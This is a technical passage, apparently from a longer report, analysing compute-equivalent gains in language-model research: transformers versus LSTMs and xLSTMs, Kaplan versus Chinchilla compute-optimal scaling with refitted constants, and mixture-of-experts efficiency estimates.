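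The last two rows use the same lines and the same budget, but their results differ tenfold because the third row assigns the budget to the LSTM and the fourth assigns it to the transformer. Both results are correct. The third row shows how much compute a transformer saves in matching the LSTM that a laboratory would otherwise have trained. The fourth shows how much compute it would take to match a 2023 transformer, a much better model, without the transformer architecture.

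The gain's growth rate also depends on which model's compute it is measured against. The gain multiplies by 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute and by 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's. At smaller scales, the lines meet near 10¹³ FLOP, and an LSTM should do better below that point if the lines stay straight. Droppo and Elibol saw such a reversal in speech models.

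Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. For 2023, they give 352-fold for the change from an LSTM to an early transformer, which has retro components and uses the less efficient balance of parameters and data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The 352 is close to the 365 in the table by coincidence. An early transformer is several times less efficient than a modern one, so its gain should be far below 365 when the LSTM's compute is fixed. The 352 fits the published lines only if the transformer's compute is fixed instead.

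Their total gain from all innovations up to 2023 is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 72 percent of that comes from the change from LSTM to early transformer. The remaining gain, about 9.5-fold, comes from compute-optimal scaling, small improvements to components, and mixture-of-experts models, for which they took a 2-fold gain from the literature. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and they think better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the difference.

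### How much depends on extrapolation

The experiments cover very little of the compute range to which the results apply. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times that. By the same rule, the largest LSTM run took only about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Since the fits start at 10¹⁶, this would leave less than one order of magnitude of compute for estimating the LSTM's exponent.

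Even the 29-fold gain seems to depend partly on extrapolation. The transformers got below a loss of 4.4, but the fitted line puts the largest LSTM at about 5.0, and reaching 4.4 would take roughly 25 times more compute than it used. The gain at a loss of 5.3 is much firmer because both architectures reached that level. The 3,600-fold figure requires extending the LSTM line nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM.

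Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the gain over such distances. If the true exponents were 0.0675 and 0.0925, which round to nearly the published values, the gain would be about 1,600-fold instead of 3,600-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the fits, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the lines held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million without that restriction. The narrower range is more reasonable, because the runs show roughly where the lines are at 10¹⁶ FLOP. It still spans a factor of 74 and includes the 22,000-fold estimate, so the experiments can neither confirm nor refute that estimate.

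The revision of the paper gives a practical example of this sensitivity:

| Estimated gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| LSTM to modern transformer, loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to transformer, 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to early transformer, 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All innovations, up to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

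The gains at small scale went up slightly, while the total for 2023 fell by half.

The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is also low for the leading models of 2023. It comes from a trend through notable models, and Gopher had already used 44 times as much in 2021. At Gopher's compute, the same two lines give gains of about 1,050 with the LSTM's compute fixed and 16,000 with the transformer's. If the lines hold, the paper's figures understate the transformer's value to the largest developers. But those gains are extrapolated even further beyond what experiments have tested.

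### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better training recipe for LSTMs could narrow the gap or change the slope. They point to SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of its disadvantage. Many researchers spent several years finding the best way to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs.

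The transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's. The transformer's 0.093 agrees with a larger study by Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, but with different text and a different tokenizer. The LSTM's 0.067 has not been checked comparably on text. If its true exponent were 0.075 and its line still passed through the same point at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain with the LSTM's compute fixed at the 2023 budget would be about 110 instead of 365.

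Depth is a particular concern because the LSTMs had one layer at every width, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider, reaching 16 layers at the largest size. One layer was reasonable for networks this narrow, but by Droppo and Elibol's rule, an LSTM with 1,024 units should have four. A line fitted to one-layer networks may not describe deeper ones.

Many of the parameters also have little to do with the architecture. A network stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 32, these lists take up 1.6 million parameters, almost all of those in the smallest models. In the largest transformer, they account for about 13 million of the 29 million. Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend in loss became less clear when they counted these parameters, and later work traced part of the error in their recommendations to how such parameters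 were handled in small models. Exponents measured on models this small may change in larger models, where the rest of the network holds most of the parameters.

The 128-token passages, on the other hand, probably understate the transformer's advantage. With 1,024-token passages, the gap might be wider even at small scale. These experiments don't show whether this effect outweighs that of tuning the LSTM less thoroughly.

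### Comparison with the other estimates

To support their 77-fold gain for 2017, Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 60-fold gain that they wrongly attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold. The figure near 60 is Hernandez and Brown's result for translation, which Ho and colleagues only quote as an example.

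The other support, the 20- to 50-fold estimate from Sanderson and colleagues, involves no LSTM, so the 77-fold figure has no independent confirmation.

The experiment and the statistical estimate disagree more at large scale. At 10²² FLOP, Ho and colleagues estimate a 6.6-fold gain, with an upper limit of 28.2, while the lines extrapolated from the experiment give gains of hundreds or thousands. The two studies don't compare quite the same things. The older models in the statistical data include many that researchers had refined up to 2023, and the formula assigns general improvements over the years to its yearly term. The form of the formula also keeps the transformer's gain nearly constant. The experiment allows the gain to grow with scale but has no data above 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain at 10²² FLOP therefore remains unsettled, though at small scale both studies find a gain somewhat below 10-fold.

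The LSTM translation system RNMT+ is harder to reconcile with a large gain. It used roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for English to French and slightly outscored a transformer trained with similar compute. At that budget, the fitted lines predict a more than 60-fold gain for the transformer, even with the LSTM's compute held fixed. Translation differs from predicting web text, and its sentences are short. But RNMT+ also had attention and a more modern training recipe, which the LSTM in the text experiment lacked, and together these may have removed most of the disadvantage. If so, much of the transformer's measured gain over a plain LSTM comes from adding attention and better training methods, and less from giving up recurrence.

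### Modern recurrent networks as a test

With newer recurrent networks, researchers can test recurrence in language models at much larger scale. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the runs took from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, so even the smallest were larger than any in the experiment with classic LSTMs. Both architectures were trained on 8,192-token passages from the same filtered web text, with nearly the same recipe.

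The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. Its exponent was slightly smaller, 0.047 against 0.050 at 22 tokens per parameter, and the difference was similar or smaller at higher ratios of tokens to parameters. These exponents aren't directly comparable with 0.067 and 0.093 because Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor. A line through the total loss flattens as a model approaches the floor, even if the reducible loss keeps falling at the same rate. Since the xLSTM's loss is lower, this effect could account for some or all of the difference in exponents.

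The ratio of the two exponents in each study is more informative because it determines how fast the transformer improves relative to the recurrent network.

| Study | Recurrent network | Recurrent exponent | Transformer exponent | Ratio | Change in the transformer's relative efficiency per thousandfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | LSTM | 0.167 | 0.197 | 0.85 | 2.9-fold |
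| Gundlach and colleagues, text | LSTM | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.72 | 6.9-fold |
| Beck and colleagues, text | xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.94 | 1.5-fold |

In the last row, the xLSTM starts ahead and its lead may shrink slowly, but the transformer never caught up over the range that Beck and colleagues tested.

The xLSTM gained its lead mainly by using less compute to connect distant words. The compute it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the passage. By Droppo and Elibol's count, attention accounts for more than half the multiplications in any transformer layer narrower than about 1,365 units when the passage has 8,192 tokens. An xLSTM can use that compute for more parameters. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute was larger than the best transformer, and that the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line when they plotted loss against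 model size. The xLSTM also led on 2,048-token passages, but by less.

The comparison may favor the xLSTM, since the xLSTM's developers ran the comparison and took the training recipe from their own earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. The classic LSTM experiment had the opposite problem. But Beck and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies that support their result. One found that several architectures whose compute grows linearly with sequence length scaled about as well as transformers, and the other found that hybrids of such architectures with transformers could do better than transformers alone.

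These results are evidence against the idea that any network with a running memory must have a worse exponent. They don't show whether the classic LSTM has a worse exponent, because the xLSTM in the study differs from it in the features that might matter. The xLSTM's gates don't depend on the previous hidden state, so it can process a whole training passage in parallel. Its memory is a table of numbers instead of a single list and can hold much more. It also alternates its recurrent layers with the kind of feed-forward layers used in transformers, and it benefits from years of experience training transformers.

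The classic LSTM's smaller exponent could therefore come from its limited memory, its chain of dependent gates, its shallow design or its training recipe. Training classic LSTM cells inside modern layers, with a modern recipe and at several scales, would help separate these causes. Until someone does this, the 352-fold figure is best read as an estimate of an early transformer's advantage over one LSTM recipe.

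## Calculating the gain from compute-optimal scaling

The gain from compute-optimal scaling is easier to calculate than the transformer's because calculating it means comparing two ways of allocating the same compute budget for the same kind of network. A single loss formula covers both, so nobody has to train an old design at modern scale. Even so, the estimated gain for the largest compute budgets of 2022 ranges from a factor of about 2 to more than 20, depending on the constants in the formula and how developers chose model sizes before the change.

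### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, for a training compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. Larger models learned more from each token in their experiments, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as C^0.5.

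Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for parameters in three ways. First, they trained models of a range of sizes for four different lengths of time each and found the size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine amounts of compute between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and found the best model size for each, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted the formula L(N, D) to all the runs, which gave 0.46. For the amount of compute used to train Gopher, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, while Gopher had 280 billion. The usual rule of thumb drawn from their results is 20 training tokens per parameter.

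Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends couldn't continue forever. Under their rule, the amount of training text grows so slowly with compute that, at some budget, the predicted loss is lower than that much text can support. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. The following year, Gopher's compute budget was two-thirds of their estimate.

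### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla's lead over Gopher at equal compute was large on some of the tests that Hoffmann and colleagues ran and small on others.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
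| Natural Questions, five examples given | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did worse on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. In 2021, a group of forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise by 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. Chinchilla's lead of 7.6 points equals a little over a year of the forecast progress.

Some of Chinchilla's lead may come from its better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam) and its slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. In a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, the model sized by the 2022 rule clearly outperformed the one sized by the earlier rule.

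Neither test gives a compute-equivalent gain. Measuring one would require a well-proportioned model trained with just enough compute to match Gopher, and nobody trained one, so the gain has to be calculated from the loss formula.

### From an allocation to a gain

Gundlach and colleagues take the 2022 loss formula as the truth and ask how much compute the 2020 rule wastes. The calculation runs as follows:

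1. Divide a budget C by the 2020 rule, with N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27 tokens.
2. Put these into L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 to get the loss.
3. Find the smaller budget C′ that reaches the same loss when divided in the best way. For a reducible loss r, it is about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / r^6.5.
4. Divide C by C′.

Combining the steps gives a CEG function:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

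Inside the brackets, the first term is the loss due to limited parameters and the second is the loss due to limited text.

| Budget C (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Reducible loss | Smaller budget C′ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 0.94 | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.54 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.34 | 5.7 × 10²² | 18 |

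The two rules give the same model at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the gain there is 1. With less compute, the 2020 rule makes models too small, and the gain rises slightly, to 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP. With more compute, the rule makes models too large. At 10²⁴ FLOP, limited training text adds 0.31 to the loss and limited parameters add only 0.03, so most of the compute used to enlarge the network is wasted.

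The gain therefore depends strongly on scale. The network is the same under both rules, and the gain grows because the rules move further apart as scale increases. In the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, the gain depended on scale because the fitted lines had different slopes.

Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler formula for budgets from about 10²³ FLOP upward, 6.13 × 10⁻¹² · C^0.508. At 10²⁴ FLOP it gives 9.5, while the full formula gives 17.6. The simpler formula leaves out the loss due to limited parameters, which is only 9 percent of the reducible loss at this budget, but raising the sum to the power 6.5 increases the error to almost a factor of two. The error is larger at 10²³ FLOP, where the simpler formula gives 3.0 instead of 7.3.

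### A better fit to the same training runs

The constants in the full formula are also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the color of a dot. They found that the published constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss due to limited text by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed.

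The early stop explains another oddity. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent from this method. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, when the study had fewer than 500. Their new fit is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

With the new constants, the formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's. The old constants gave about 70, even though the formula was meant to justify Chinchilla's ratio.

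Repeating the calculation of the gain with each set of constants gives the following results:

| Constants | Gain at 10²⁰ | Gain at 10²² | Gain at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.2 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.1 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Refitted | 1.1 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

Gundlach and colleagues use the rounded constants. Their figure for the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 3.7, which falls to 2.3 with the refitted constants. The refitted constants are also uncertain, especially the 2,085, which has a standard error of about 1,300.

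The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter is much better established than the size of the efficiency gain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

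### How developers had divided their budgets

A gain of 18, or even 7.8, applies only to a developer who followed the C^0.73 rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear what rule the developers used. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues say in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that the 2020 work influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Those models did not necessarily follow the formula, but the sizes of the leading models can show how closely they matched it.

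The table compares four models with the 2020 rule, as Gundlach and colleagues state it. The last two columns show how much less compute a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss, calculated by applying the loss formula to each model's actual size and amount of training text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
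|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 510 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 720 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1,070 billion | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2,340 billion | 3.6 | 1.7 |

All four were between a quarter and a half of the size the rule would have given them. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many developers copied GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and made the model bigger. The saving over what developers actually did was probably about two- to threefold. This estimate assumes that constants fitted to one laboratory's models and text also hold for the others, which is reasonable for Gopher and less certain for the rest.

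*Algorithmic progress in language models* made a similar estimate earlier, with a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. At PaLM's budget, M(C) gives about 26. The difference is probably because Ho and colleagues represent the older advice by minimizing a loss formula in N and D instead of using the C^0.73 rule, which gives different results. Kaplan and colleagues published one such formula. At GPT-3's budget, its minimum is near 140 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens, fairly close to the real GPT-3, while the C^0.73 rule gives 510 billion parameters and only about 100 billion tokens.

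### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for every run, so a run that stopped early never got the benefit of a falling learning rate. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little. They reproduced the 2020 setup, then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two collections of web text, the exponent for parameters changed as follows:

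| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.)

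The output layer turns a network's final result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates compute by about 10 percent for the experiment's larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted 1.6 billion tokens, more than a small model should train on in total. Small models needed extra text to get through it, which made it look as if larger models needed little more text than small ones. The batches were also so large that a small model got only a few hundred updates.

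Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took the 2022 loss formula, removed embedding parameters (the lists of numbers stored for each vocabulary token) from the counts, and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. The simulated exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.74 without the embedding parameters and 0.49 with them. Their explanation doesn't include warmup, but both studies trace the error to effects that shrink as models grow. The 2020 rule was fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it failed when developers extended it to models a hundred times larger.

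### Whether correcting a mistake counts as progress

The gain from compute-optimal scaling is worth counting even though it involved no invention. The 2022 study corrected an error from 2020, and developers could have divided their compute budgets better all along. Finding the correction took a large set of experiments. For a developer training a model in 2022, it was as useful as an invention that saved the same amount of compute.

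The objection is stronger over a longer period. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, by their estimate, researchers typically trained models that were too small for too long. If their advice moved the field away from a better practice, part of the later gain only recovered that loss and shouldn't count toward the total gain since 2012.

Gundlach and colleagues assume an optimal division of the budget for both the LSTM at the start and the modern transformer at the end. Their intermediate step is an early transformer that follows the 2020 rule, which lowers the gain from the LSTM to the transformer by a factor of 3.7. The move to compute-optimal scaling then restores that factor. If neither rule had existed, their total gain of 3,360 would be the same, but the transformer's share of it would be larger.

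### Training beyond the optimum

Many developers have since gone above 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described training medium-sized models on more text than is compute-optimal as increasingly common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained, to make them small and cheap to run.

The refitted formula shows how much extra training compute this takes. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a 29-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens per parameter. An optimally proportioned model could reach the same loss with 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but it would have 74 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model uses 9 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token, so it makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 4.3 trillion tokens in use.

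Measured by training compute alone, this choice has a gain of 0.6, so it looks like a step backward. Studies that compare recent models by training compute will therefore understate how much their developers' methods have improved, unless they allow for overtraining. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also vary with the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 DeepSeek study in which higher-quality text favored larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues tested one of the same datasets and got a result much closer to the 2022 rule. They suspect DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text.

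## Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones at equal compute

Estimates of how much less training compute mixture-of-experts (MoE) models need than dense ones range from about 1.4-fold to more than 40-fold. Most of the spread arises because researchers chose different dense models for comparison, different numbers of experts and different lengths of training, and each choice can change the result several-fold.

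### How routing works

Besides attention, an ordinary transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The experts of an MoE model replace this network in some or all layers. *Switch Transformers* describes what happens to each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a small learned table, which gives one score per expert.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four experts become 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent.
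3. It picks the most probable expert, or the top few.
4. The chosen experts process the token. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's probability and adds the results.

The router can learn because of the multiplication in the last step. Each expert is either chosen or not, so a slight change in the scores usually doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it does change the multiplier.

A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts. To prevent this, developers add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the number of experts times the sum of f·P over all experts, where f is the share of tokens an expert receives and P is the average probability the router assigns it. With four experts, this quantity is 1 if the load is even and 4 if one expert gets everything. Developers also limit how many tokens each expert can take per batch. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and 25 percent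 spare room, the limit is 125 tokens per expert. In the Switch experiments, typically less than 1 percent of tokens were sent to an expert that was already full.

An example shows how far the number of active parameters can fall below the total. Take a layer 1,000 units wide, with 4 million parameters in attention and 8 million in the feed-forward network. Replacing that network with 64 experts of the same size, one of them active per token, gives

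total parameters: 4 million + 64 × 8 million = 516 million

active parameters: 4 million + 8 million = 12 million

The router adds only 64,000 more. Training takes about 72 million operations per token, the same as for a dense layer 1/43 the size.

This MoE layer can reasonably be compared with several dense baselines. A dense layer with 12 million parameters uses the same compute per token, and the MoE layer should easily outperform it. A dense layer with 516 million parameters takes up the same memory but uses 43 times as much compute per token, and it would probably outperform the MoE layer if both were trained on the same text. Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires a third baseline, the dense model that reaches the same loss with the least compute, but few studies have used one.

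### The Switch Transformer's sevenfold speedup

The best-known figure comes from a comparison with T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million parameters. A Switch model with 64 experts and the same compute per token needed 60,000 training steps to reach the loss that T5-Base reached in 450,000, which is 7.5 times fewer, and it took one-seventh of the time.

T5-Base was a weak baseline by that point. After 450,000 steps of about a million tokens each, it had trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio. A larger dense model should reach the same loss with less compute. *Switch Transformers* reports a speedup of only 2.5-fold over T5-Large, which has 739 million parameters and uses 3.5 times as many operations per token as T5-Base.

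The paper's timings also allow an estimate of the gain in operations. To reach a loss of 1.50, T5-Large took 131.1 hours at 470 examples per second, and a Switch model with 128 experts took 62.8 hours at 1,000 examples per second, so both processed about 220 million examples. T5-Large used 3.5 times as many operations per example, so the Switch model's gain was about 3.4-fold in compute, compared with 2.1-fold in time. The gain in time is smaller because routing slows the hardware down. The 3.4-fold estimate may be somewhat high because T5-Large was trained well past the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters.

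### Gains that shrink as models grow

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, carried out the first large study of how the gain depends on size. They trained 168 models at DeepMind, with three methods of routing, six sizes from 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, and 2 to 512 experts. Routing lowered the loss in every case, but by less in larger models. Their basic formula is

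log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The fitted c was positive for all three methods, which means that extra experts help less as N increases. (The full version also makes the benefit level off at a few hundred experts.)

According to the formula, a 15-million-parameter model with 64 experts and the best routing method is equivalent to a dense model about 6 times larger. The factor falls to about 3 at 1.3 billion parameters and to 1 at 937 billion, where routing no longer helps. With the other two routing methods, it reaches 1 at about 85 billion. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so these factors are also ratios of training compute.

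The gain also depends on the test text. One model with 32 experts and 110 million active parameters matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the main test, a gain of 3.4 times. It matched a dense model of 284 million parameters on LAMBADA (2.6 times) and one of 535 million on a text collection called the Pile (4.9 times).

The study's weakness is that every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. A model with 937 billion parameters therefore got only one token for every seven parameters, far fewer than a practical training run would use. A shortage of text also hurts MoE models sooner than dense ones, because in a model with 64 experts, each expert is trained on only about 1/64 of the tokens. Clark and colleagues warned that their cutoffs depend heavily on the amount of training and should rise as training increases. In a small check with 15-million-parameter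 models, training on four times as much text lowered the loss by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts.

### Smaller experts and gains that grow

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. The study varied both the amount of training, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and the size of the experts. Earlier designs had usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. A granularity of G means splitting every expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many experts. This leaves the number of active and total parameters unchanged, apart from a larger router.

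Smaller experts allow more combinations. Choosing one expert out of 64 gives 64 possibilities, while choosing two half-sized experts out of 128 gives 8,128. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates this with texts on three topics in three languages. A layer that uses one expert per token needs nine experts to cover every pairing of topic and language, but a layer that uses two needs six, one for each topic and one for each language.

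From more than 100 training runs with 64 times the usual feed-forward parameters, plus dense models for comparison, Krajewski and colleagues obtained these formulas, in which N is the total number of parameters:

MoE: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

The gain is the ratio of the compute each kind of model needs to reach the same loss. For a loss of 2.49, the paper's best MoE model has 1 billion active parameters and 43 billion in total, trains on 29 billion tokens and uses 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The best dense model, by the second formula, has 3.7 billion parameters, trains on 162 billion tokens and uses 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gain is therefore 19-fold, in line with the 20-fold gain the paper reports for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. The smaller experts account for only about a factor of 2 of this, by the first formula.

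The paper also projects a gain above 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The published coefficients give only about 28-fold at 5 × 10²⁵, although rounding could explain much of the difference. The projection also goes far past the data. The largest MoE model had about 86 million active parameters, so no MoE run can have used more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.47, far below other estimates for web text, which is another reason for caution.

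### Why the two studies disagree

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier work's fixed training length and fixed expert size. They argue that large dense models overtake MoE models when training is too short, but that MoE models' advantage keeps growing as models get larger if each is trained for the right length.

However, their own formulas don't reproduce this. The term for limited training text is smaller for the MoE model whenever D exceeds roughly 1,300 tokens, which is about two pages of text. At 130 billion tokens, the formulas put the MoE model ahead at every size, with no crossover like the one Clark and colleagues predicted. Training length may still be the right explanation, but these formulas don't support it.

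*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the best way to divide a compute budget between compute per token and number of tokens, separately for dense and MoE models. At 10²² FLOP, its fits imply that the best MoE model uses 44 percent less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. Training both on the same amount of text therefore puts the MoE model at a disadvantage, which grows with the budget. This result and the check on 15-million-parameter models make it likely that the gain shrank mostly because the number of tokens was fixed at 130 billion.

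### A sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models, mostly with budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for dense and MoE models. MoE's gain over dense models depended mainly on the compute budget and the share of experts active on each token. With compute per token fixed, adding inactive experts always helped, down to the lowest active share they tried, 0.8 percent.

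For a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active and the best expert size, their formula gives these gains (with the logarithms in the bases that reproduce the paper's own figure for 10²²):

| Compute budget (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.6 |
| 10²² | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 11.5 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but the researchers tested the one for 10²² by training two larger models. Ling-mini-beta, the MoE model, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used 7.2 times as much compute. The MoE model averaged 45.5 on a wide set of tests and the dense model 44.0. Results on individual tests varied a lot, with the MoE model 16 points ahead on one programming test and 12 points behind on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The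 two models' final training losses differed by about 0.01.

This is the most convincing large gain for MoE, because one team trained both models on the same text and had predicted the result. But the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model was overtrained, at 164 tokens per parameter. The refitted Chinchilla formula suggests that a dense model with a better ratio of tokens to parameters could have reached the same loss with about a third less compute, which would lower the gain to about 5. A better ratio would have saved compute for the MoE model too, so the true figure is probably between 5 and 7. The MoE model also needs almost three times as much memory as the dense one.

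Tian and colleagues give two reasons why their gains are lower than the earlier study's 20-fold estimate. That study used the same training settings for every run, which can favor one kind of model, and its models were sparser, with one sixty-fourth of the expert parameters active instead of one thirty-second. Tian and colleagues also found that loss was lowest at a granularity of about 12 by their definition, or 24 by the earlier study's, and rose when experts were made smaller.

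### Equal memory as well as equal compute

In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025), Li, Xuyang and colleagues compared MoE models with dense models that had the same total number of parameters. This test is much harder for MoE, but realistic for a developer with limited memory. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion.

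At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best MoE model had 20 percent of its parameters active. Its error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match it. The MoE models outperformed the dense one at equal compute only when between 15 and 48 percent of their parameters were active. The gain was larger for the bigger models on practical tests, where a 7-billion-parameter MoE model beat a dense one with 1.9 times the compute in every category.

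The two studies held different things fixed, so the best share of 20 percent doesn't contradict the finding that fewer active experts are always better. A sparser model with the same total parameters uses fewer of them on each token, whereas a sparser model with the same compute per token has more parameters in total, and its only disadvantage is that it needs more memory.

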